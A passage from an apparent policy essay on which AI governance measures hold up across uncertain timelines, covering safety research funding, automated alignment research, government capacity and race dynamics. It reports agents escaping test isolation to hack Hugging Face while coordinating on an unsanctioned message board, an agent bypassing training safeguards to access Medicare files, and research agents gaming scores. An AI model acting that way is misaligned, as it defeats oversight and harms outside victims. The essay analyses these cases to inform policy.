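| International coordination | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| More computing infrastructure | Yes, very urgent | Yes | Not covered |
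| AI for defence against cyberattacks | Yes, very urgent | Not on the list | Yes, as a benefit of wider use |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | Yes | Not on the list | Yes |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Not covered | Not on the list | Yes |

The first four measures appear in some form in all three columns. All four would help people learn about AI or how to make it safe, and none would by itself stop a company from training or releasing a model. No column includes a licensing law or a halt to development.

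Some of the measures may also conflict. The Centre wants AI to defend critical infrastructure because attacks now move too fast for people to respond. But to respond in time, a defensive system may need the authority to disconnect part of a power grid without waiting for human approval, and the joint article opposes giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems. A government that adopts both measures will have to decide how much the system may do on its own.

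### What agreement proves

These lists may partly reflect what is cheap and politically easy. The Centre says it preferred feasible measures to politically difficult ones, so a politically difficult policy that would do well in every future could have missed the final twenty. This can't explain the whole list, because three of the twenty, including unifying capital markets, received the lowest rating for political feasibility. But none of the lists divides a fixed budget, and agreeing that safety research is valuable in every future is much easier than agreeing on what to cut to pay for it.

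General wording can also hide disagreements about how strong a policy should be. In the table, "more information from developers" covers both the voluntary code of practice that the Centre would promote and the mandatory transparency that the joint article calls for. Similarly, people who all support funding alignment research may disagree once they have to set a figure. Someone who regards alignment as one safeguard among several might be satisfied with a budget that would seem far too small to someone who expects every other safeguard to fail.

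The two camps in the joint article also disagree less about the next few years than about the long run. They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did when they were writing. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of them tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. Support from both camps for a policy covering those years is therefore weaker evidence that it holds up under uncertainty than the gap between their forecasts, 2030 and the second half of the century, suggests. If AI progresses faster than both camps expected, their agreement may not last.

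When forecasts change, people who disagree about timelines can come to support the same policy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting about the global risks of AGI where timeline estimates varied widely. Several participants observed that experts had come to expect AGI sooner, which strengthened the case for early precautions. That case would weaken if their forecasts lengthened again.

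The three columns are also not independent. The Centre took many of its candidate policies from RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which it produced jointly with the RAND centre that published the study by Sarma and colleagues. Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who were on opposite sides of the joint article, both gave feedback on that study. A measure that appears in all three columns therefore does not have three separate endorsements.

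People who read and comment on one another's work may also overlook the same possibilities. The Centre's slowest scenario still has AI improving steadily, and Sarma and colleagues set stagnation aside. Neither tested its recommendations against a collapse in AI investment, which could leave a government with expensive data centres that nobody wants to use. The joint article brought together two groups of researchers who already favoured some government oversight. It included nobody who wants governments to stay out of AI or who argues for an immediate halt.

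Even so, agreement between people who expect different futures is better evidence than agreement between people who share a forecast. *AI 2027* calls for companies to report on automated AI research because it could lead to superhuman AI within years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that, but they think openness about AI development is useful anyway. If one side's forecast is wrong, the other side's reason for the policy still holds. Each side is also well placed to notice how a measure might fail in the future it expects. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to a reporting rule that did serious damage in a world of gradual change.

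But this only shows that a policy is better than doing nothing in both futures. Suppose, with invented scores again, that doing nothing gets 70 if AI remains a normal technology and 10 if it becomes superhuman within a decade. A disclosure law gets 75 and 15, so both camps support it. A licensing law gets 40 and 60, so only people who expect superhuman AI support it. The largest regret is 45 for the disclosure law and 35 for the licensing law, so a government that wanted to minimise its largest regret would choose the licensing law, even though the two camps disagree about it.

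## Does public money for safety research pay off in every future?

All three lists of recommended measures include safety research. A government setting a budget for it has to ask who would pay for the research otherwise, how long the results would take, and how useful they would be if AI arrives sooner or later than expected.

The case for public money starts with the claim that safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. For example, once a method for detecting when an AI model is lying is published, every developer can adopt it, including competitors of the company that paid for it, and it protects many people who are not that company's customers. A company that counts only its own costs and revenue will therefore spend less on such research than it is worth to society.

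Companies pay for some safety research because customers dislike chatbots that invent facts or obey a hacker. The funding shortfall should be largest for research that has no paying customers. The US National Science Foundation gave this reason when it announced AI Forge, a university research programme it runs with the military research agency DARPA. It said that many of the AI problems that matter most to national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. AI Forge covers interpretability (making a model's decisions understandable to people), control (keeping a model within set limits and being able to show that it stays within them) and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA hopes the programme will make these problems less risky for companies to invest in later (DARPA 2026).

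Safety research can't pay off in every future, but funding it is defensible because the government loses little in the futures where it proves useless. Research takes years, so a government has to fund it before knowing whether it will be needed. The results and trained people should keep some value whether AI comes soon or late, though possibly very little. If ordinary engineering is enough to make AI safe, companies will probably do so without public money. If transformative AI is eighteen months away, a project that starts now may finish too late.

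### How timing changes what to fund

Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examines when work against threats to humanity's survival is most valuable. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of making out a distant threat. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that it was the wrong one, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

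He set four considerations against this:

- **Course setting:** If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- **Self-improvement:** Someone who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth:** An hour spent bringing people into a field might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** Some research has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

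Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of at most a couple of years. He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to training, growth and choosing a direction, and that more specific research should follow. He allowed for some early technical work because it could show whether the risk was credible and make the subject respectable in universities.

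That decade ended in 2024. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey he cited expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, about 25 years away. Ord's current median is 2038, twelve years away, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to put off specific research than it was then.

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A five-year project therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline, even if it becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives first. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. But he also expects safety work to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work now more valuable. This gain is sometimes larger than the value a long project loses to the risk of finishing late.

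Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that society may be underinvesting in preparation for scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they are unlikely, because nobody will have time to address them later. Ord agrees that governments should hedge more against early arrival. He is less sure that AI safety specialists should, because he thinks they may already be betting on it.

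### A doctorate or a one-year grant

AI Forge is an example of short-term funding. Under the programme, DARPA plans university projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. A government could instead spend the same money on a five-year doctoral programme.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the one-year grant pays an experienced team to produce 10 units of useful research. The results become dated, so they count for 7 units if transformative AI arrives in eight years and 3 if it arrives in twenty. The doctoral programme produces nothing in its first two years and a total of 3 units by the end of the fifth. Its graduates then add 2 units a year beyond what their salaries would otherwise have bought, and they can choose topics that are still relevant.

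| Use of the money | AI in 2 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 20 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grant | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| Doctoral programme | 0 | 9 | 33 | 10 |
| Half on each | 5 | 8 | 18 | 15 |

The programme has the smallest maximum regret, even though it achieves nothing if AI comes in two years. But the table gives a unit of research the same value in all three futures. If AI is two years away, little other work will be finished in time, so each result might matter four times as much. The grant then scores 40 in that future and the programme still scores zero. The largest regrets become 30 for the grant, 40 for the programme and 20 for an even split, so the government should split the money.

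An official willing to assign probabilities to these futures would get a clearer answer. If the eight-year and twenty-year futures are equally likely, the programme has the higher expected value unless the two-year future has more than about a 62 percent chance. With the fourfold weighting, the threshold is about 29 percent. Ord's one-in-five estimate for any arrival within five years is below both thresholds.

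Most of the programme's score comes from what graduates do after they finish. If half of them leave safety research, the programme scores 6 in the eight-year future and 18 in the twenty-year one. With the fourfold weighting, the grant alone then has the smallest maximum regret, at 15. A government that funds doctorates but no jobs for the graduates may waste much of the money.

### What governments spend

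DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, plans to give the country's AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The money is meant to maintain current operations, and inflation will reduce what it buys. It covers all the institute's work, including testing AI models, so it overstates spending on research. The last four years add up to £240 million, about 0.4 percent of the department's research and development budget. The main public research funder will spend £1.6 billion on AI of all kinds over a similar period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

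The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, but not all of that is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes a separate scheme that gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. Some of this money may come out of the institute's own budget, so adding the figures together could count it twice.

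In the United States, AI Forge is the most relevant recent programme, but NSF's announcement gives no overall budget. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A 2023 NSF programme on safe learning systems came to $10.9 million, including money from two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's $100 million investment with Capital One and Intel funds AI institutes working on subjects such as mental health and materials discovery, so it should not be counted as safety research. None of these figures is a federal total.

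The best-known figure for the European Union is the budget of Horizon Europe, its general research programme. That figure doesn't measure AI safety spending either, because the programme also covers subjects such as medicine and energy.

The British figures support the claim about regret, because the country would have lost only a small part of its research budget if the institute's work proved useless. But the figures also suggest limits on what the money can do if AI turns out to be very hard to make safe.

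### Does safety research also speed up AI?

One objection is that some "safety" research mostly makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined part of this problem by comparing dozens of language models' scores on general capability tests with their scores on standard safety tests. On many of the safety tests, more capable models did better, as did models trained with more computation. A company could therefore present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety.

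Those models are now old, and the results for particular benchmarks may have changed. The study found that many of the measures didn't distinguish safety from capability, which is a problem for a government that pays for results. It didn't show that safety research had made any model more capable. A funder can repeat the comparison before it accepts a benchmark as evidence that a grant has worked.

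Research can also speed up AI by making it easier to sell, which governments present as a benefit. The UK government promoted the Alignment Project by arguing that solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust. NSF expects AI Forge's research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, would probably consider most of that a gain. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might consider it harmful if higher sales pay for more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. A government could avoid the problem by funding only research that companies have no commercial reason to want, but it might then struggle to persuade them to use the results.

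### Are there enough researchers?

Extra money achieves little if no capable researchers are free to use it. The Alignment Project's first round is some evidence against a shortage of such researchers. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

Applying doesn't prove ability, and about seven in eight applications didn't reach the shortlist. The 41 shortlisted proposals that went unfunded are better evidence. If reviewers rejected them as too weak, the limit was a shortage of capable researchers, but if the money ran out, a larger fund would have paid for more good research. The published figures don't show which happened. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, calls alignment under-resourced, although as the head of a research effort he has an interest in saying so.

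A shortage of people would be a reason to pay for training, provided there is time for it. Ord warns that growing too fast may change a field's values or make it more likely to collapse. Irregular funding is a more immediate problem, because people who move into the field expecting a particular grant may have to look elsewhere for money. In February 2026, UK ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and the AI Security Institute said applications would open that summer. By August, the institute described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*), though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

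### Research done by AI systems

AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether they can. In August, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training small, openly available models to reduce ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get past a model's safeguards).

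For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each agent wrote up its proposed training method before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one high-end chip. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

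Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 60 to 80 closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 100. A geometric mean combines the results from three to five benchmarks for each failure, and it drops to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. A method was also rejected if it significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

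The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been working on. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the people earned $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference.

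The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some would have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), most often by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from those attempts.

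In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so it provides little evidence about other dangers.

The study also answers part of the safetywashing objection. The gains came from retraining the same model, not from moving to a more capable one. But the capability check tested only for losses, so some of the methods may have made the models more capable as well as safer.

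All ten failures already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

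Combining results is difficult too. Ten papers might each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, researchers might discover the error only after the developer had released the system.

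Automated research weakens the case for paying people to fix failures that already have good tests, much as Ord warned in 2014 that better tools would make some early work a poor use of effort. It strengthens the case for paying people to find failures that nobody has tested for, and to judge whether a set of favourable results is good evidence. Chen and colleagues envisage a similar division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. A doctoral student starting now would finish around 2031, so a programme that trains students mainly to run standard experiments is a poor investment.

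### Which research holds up

Finding new failures and building tests to measure them is useful on almost any timeline. If transformative AI is close, automated researchers need those tests immediately. If it is far off, new kinds of systems will need new tests, and old tests will stop being informative as models improve. The work needs steady funding because a single large grant would pay for tests that soon go out of date.

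Methods for checking research done by AI also hold up well. Developers need them as soon as they rely on AI systems to assess the next model. In a slower future, they would still help other sciences that use AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with problems that experts have already solved but the AI hasn't seen, so that researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer misses. A project like that could produce results within a year.

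The value of other kinds of research depends more on which future arrives. Fixes for today's models matter most if transformative AI comes soon and resembles them, and companies can increasingly find such fixes cheaply. Interpretability tools designed for one type of model may lose their value if another type replaces it. Long theoretical projects are useful only if there is time to finish them and ordinary engineering can't solve the problem, and research on verifying treaties is useful only if governments are willing to sign them. The value of doctoral training depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives. It is a good investment on Ord's forecast, provided there are jobs for the graduates, but a poor one for a government confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2028.

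## Should governments build expertise and gather information first?

Government expertise appears on all three lists of recommended measures, along with some form of model testing and more information from developers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a detailed case for starting with these measures. Winter and Bullock both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to quickly build the ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary.

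### The argument and its price

The essay starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, or how society can best get the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
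4. Building institutions capable of that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

The third and fourth assumptions support an early start, because a government will need these institutions and can't create them at short notice. But the four assumptions don't rule out strict rules, since a government could accept them all and pass a licensing law while hiring experts. Winter and Bullock reject that option for a separate reason, which is that governments have often predicted technology badly and then struggled to undo the resulting laws.

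The essay doesn't defend the first assumption. In a later article, Bullock (2026) relies on a weaker one, since he thinks even a small chance of transformative AI in the next 15 years or so is enough. The fourth assumption implies that a government starting now may not be ready in time. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled and might not be enough if dangerous AI were imminent.

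The word "radical" in the title refers to spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures, as long as the burden on companies stays negligible. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of a measure achieving something justifies the spending a thousand times over, because it concerns the most important invention in history.

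That depends on how much the measure would help if it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one. A measure has a 5 percent chance of working, and if it works, it raises the probability of a good transition by one hundredth of a percentage point. Its expected value is:

0.05 × 0.0001 × $100 trillion = $500 million

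This would easily justify a $100 million testing agency, but not a $10 billion programme. The measure would pay for itself a thousand times over only if it cost $500,000 or less. The argument can therefore justify large spending, but not almost unlimited spending.

The same reasoning could justify heavy burdens on companies, since strict licensing might have a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock reply that slowing AI could do just as much harm, because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian states would keep developing it anyway. They prefer to rely on a rough rule that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be an exception has little reason to consider delay worse than public spending, so the strategy is less neutral between views of the future than it first appears.

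### How the measures work

A reporting rule requires developers to send information to a government office, which can keep it confidential. The Biden administration proposed one covering the results of internal safety tests and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the information, though the largest developers already run such tests. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A few years of reports would have shown officials how capabilities and safeguards were changing, and they could have based later rules on that evidence.

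A transparency rule makes the developer publish information instead. Researchers, journalists and competitors can then look for problems that a small agency might miss, and legislators can later compare what the developer promised with what it did. But public documents have to leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so Winter and Bullock want both kinds of rule.

Reporting and transparency rules don't establish whether the information developers disclose is true. An auditor can check whether a developer's safety plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it. If a government later made permission to release a model depend on such a plan, it would already have people able to check one. Audits are more intrusive than the other two measures, and Winter and Bullock would introduce them later.

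Whistleblower protection helps governments learn what companies don't tell them. Winter and Bullock want it to cover serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, because few laws apply to AI. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who objected could not have pointed to a violation. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The European Union protects people who report violations of its AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that involve no breach of EU law.

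Government evaluations give officials their own evidence about a model and staff practice before an emergency. Hiring is the hardest part, and Winter and Bullock consider it the most important measure. They favor employing more experts than current work requires, so that a government has a reserve if it suddenly needs to act. Because companies can pay many times what governments offer, Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

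### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, asks for more detail than the US state laws. Winter and Bullock point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish the kind of safety plan that leading companies already produced voluntarily.

| Rules | Main safety documents | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Position in July 2026 |
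|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed safety framework and a report on each model, some of which go to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Act duties applied, but enforcement began in August |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and a published report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | 72 hours | Not in force until January 2027 |

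Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors. This is sensible because an audit requirement achieves little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

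### The testing bodies

Mint's *AI oversight* calls the UK's AI Security Institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has since promised it an extra £120 million. The same government budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents caused by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

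The US equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until the autumn of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes an agency in poor shape. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now its acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

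The centre may get more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to give the centre a basis in law. The bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That would be ten times the current budget, but still tiny by the standards of the industry the centre examines.

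The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either body, since the European Commission can use it to demand information from developers and can fine them. But Winter and Bullock say the EU also struggles to fill AI posts, which they blame on pay, slow hiring and political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

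No federal rule required OpenAI to report the attack. California's SB 53 required reports of "critical safety incidents", but as enacted it mostly limits these to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in where nobody was hurt fits neither description.

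A broader reporting duty would have made little difference to the timing, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An audit of how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents might have helped more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. An auditor could have asked beforehand whether anyone would notice such traffic. The audit would have had to cover internal test environments as well as released models.

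Expertise alone may not have prevented the attack. LawAI (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced, within a few weeks of each other, serious failures to contain agents. The Institute is among the best-funded government testers.

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened Australian Medicare files in June, and the government learned of it only in September. AFP describes a model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website.

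A reporting duty would probably have helped more here, since the victim didn't know it had been attacked. How much it would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If the company knew in June or July, a 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay by weeks. If it found out in September, the problem was again poor monitoring. The report would also have had to reach the right government. SB 53 directs reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. Winter and Bullock recommend secure channels between allied governments, mainly for sharing information about what models can do. The Australian case is a reason to use the same channels for incidents.

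Whistleblower protection might have helped if an employee had known and managers had stayed silent. Testing models shortly before release would have come too late in both cases, because the agents did the damage during training or testing. Any policy that assumes an AI model first becomes dangerous to outsiders at release has this weakness.

### What the US government has done since June

The Trump administration's first major step in this period was a June order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It could still give officials a warning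 and some experience if the testing agency has enough staff to use the time.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of protection that the companies promise: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The summer's incidents showed the need for monitoring during training. But the accord is voluntary, and its only reference to legislation is that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

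The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's reported charter includes considering whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts by AI systems to get around safeguards.

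Clayton appears interested in such a duty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he cited another case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. He also said companies are responsible when their products hack websites. But by early December, the administration had imposed no reporting requirement.

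Congress may act first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. It would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and House Republicans hope to pass their own AI bill before then.

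Winter and Bullock opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Because Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, they thought a ban would be hard to reverse and that no federal rules would replace the state ones. They would let Congress override state laws once it has decided on a federal approach, even if that approach is not to regulate.

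### Can a government be trusted with more capacity?

A libertarian may object that an agency with new staff and powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that this could happen, but reply that most of their measures only gather information and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Their reply is reasonable for evaluations and whistleblower protection. Britain has funded a large testing institute and has not gone on to license AI models, although one country is weak evidence.

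The reply is less convincing where Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models a law covers, because an agency that can update the definition quickly can also expand its own authority. They acknowledge that reporting rules can also grow from an occasional email into a substantial burden. A legislature could limit both risks by capping what the agency may request and making the power expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

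Flexible powers also take decisions away from voters and legislators. In the United States, an agency that skips public consultation can act faster, but people lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock say governments have to balance flexibility against democratic control, and that being unprepared may lead to something far less democratic. They are referring to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will suddenly ban private work on transformative AI and run its own crash programme.

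Avoiding that outcome would be valuable, but it doesn't require the public to accept secrecy now. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the US testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* then relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to White House staff. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press notes that some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. In either case, the government could learn more about AI while voters and most legislators learn less. The essay calls for congressional oversight, but a legal duty to publish results would better answer this objection.

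The state might also abuse what it builds. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that many other measures, such as building skill at testing models, protect citizens without making it much easier for the state to threaten them.

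That is mostly right about testing skill, but it assumes the testers are honest. An administration could publish bad results about a company it disliked and withhold bad results about one it favoured. A reader commenting on Bullock's article raised a related problem. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission polices much of the technology industry, and the reader thought the ruling would make it very hard to build an expert staff there. The plan therefore needs to protect the testers' independence from the start, which the four assumptions don't mention.

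Winter and Bullock's strategy for keeping options open leaves out emergency powers, which a government might badly need in the most dangerous future. They acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, including loss of control, call for quick and decisive action by the executive. They may be right that abuse of these powers is the greater risk, but that is a judgement about which future is more likely or worse, and it can't follow from uncertainty alone.

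Finally, private oversight probably would not make government capacity unnecessary. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed private regulators certified by the government, as have the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock welcome these ideas but point out that somebody in government would still have to license the private regulators and remove incompetent ones. A group of companies also has no legal means of forcing a member to follow its standards. Bullock sees private regulators and stronger liability law as compatible with building capacity.

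This reply succeeds. Private organisations can supply expertise that governments lack, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. But the Associated Press reports that AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator. Under the White House accord, companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Someone with legal authority and technical skill must be able to check those auditors' work, and a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director is unlikely to manage that for six of the world's largest technology companies.

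## Is avoiding a race a robust policy?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build advanced AI first, in which they may neglect safety. Government expertise won't necessarily prevent one, because officials who understand the danger may still press ahead for fear of a rival. Avoiding a race can mean anything from setting up a hotline to halting work while a competitor continues. Under deep uncertainty, some of these measures are much safer choices than others.

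### How a race makes AI more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of competing teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- μ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions.
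- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

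Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This could happen because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. The *n* teams then all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

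*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

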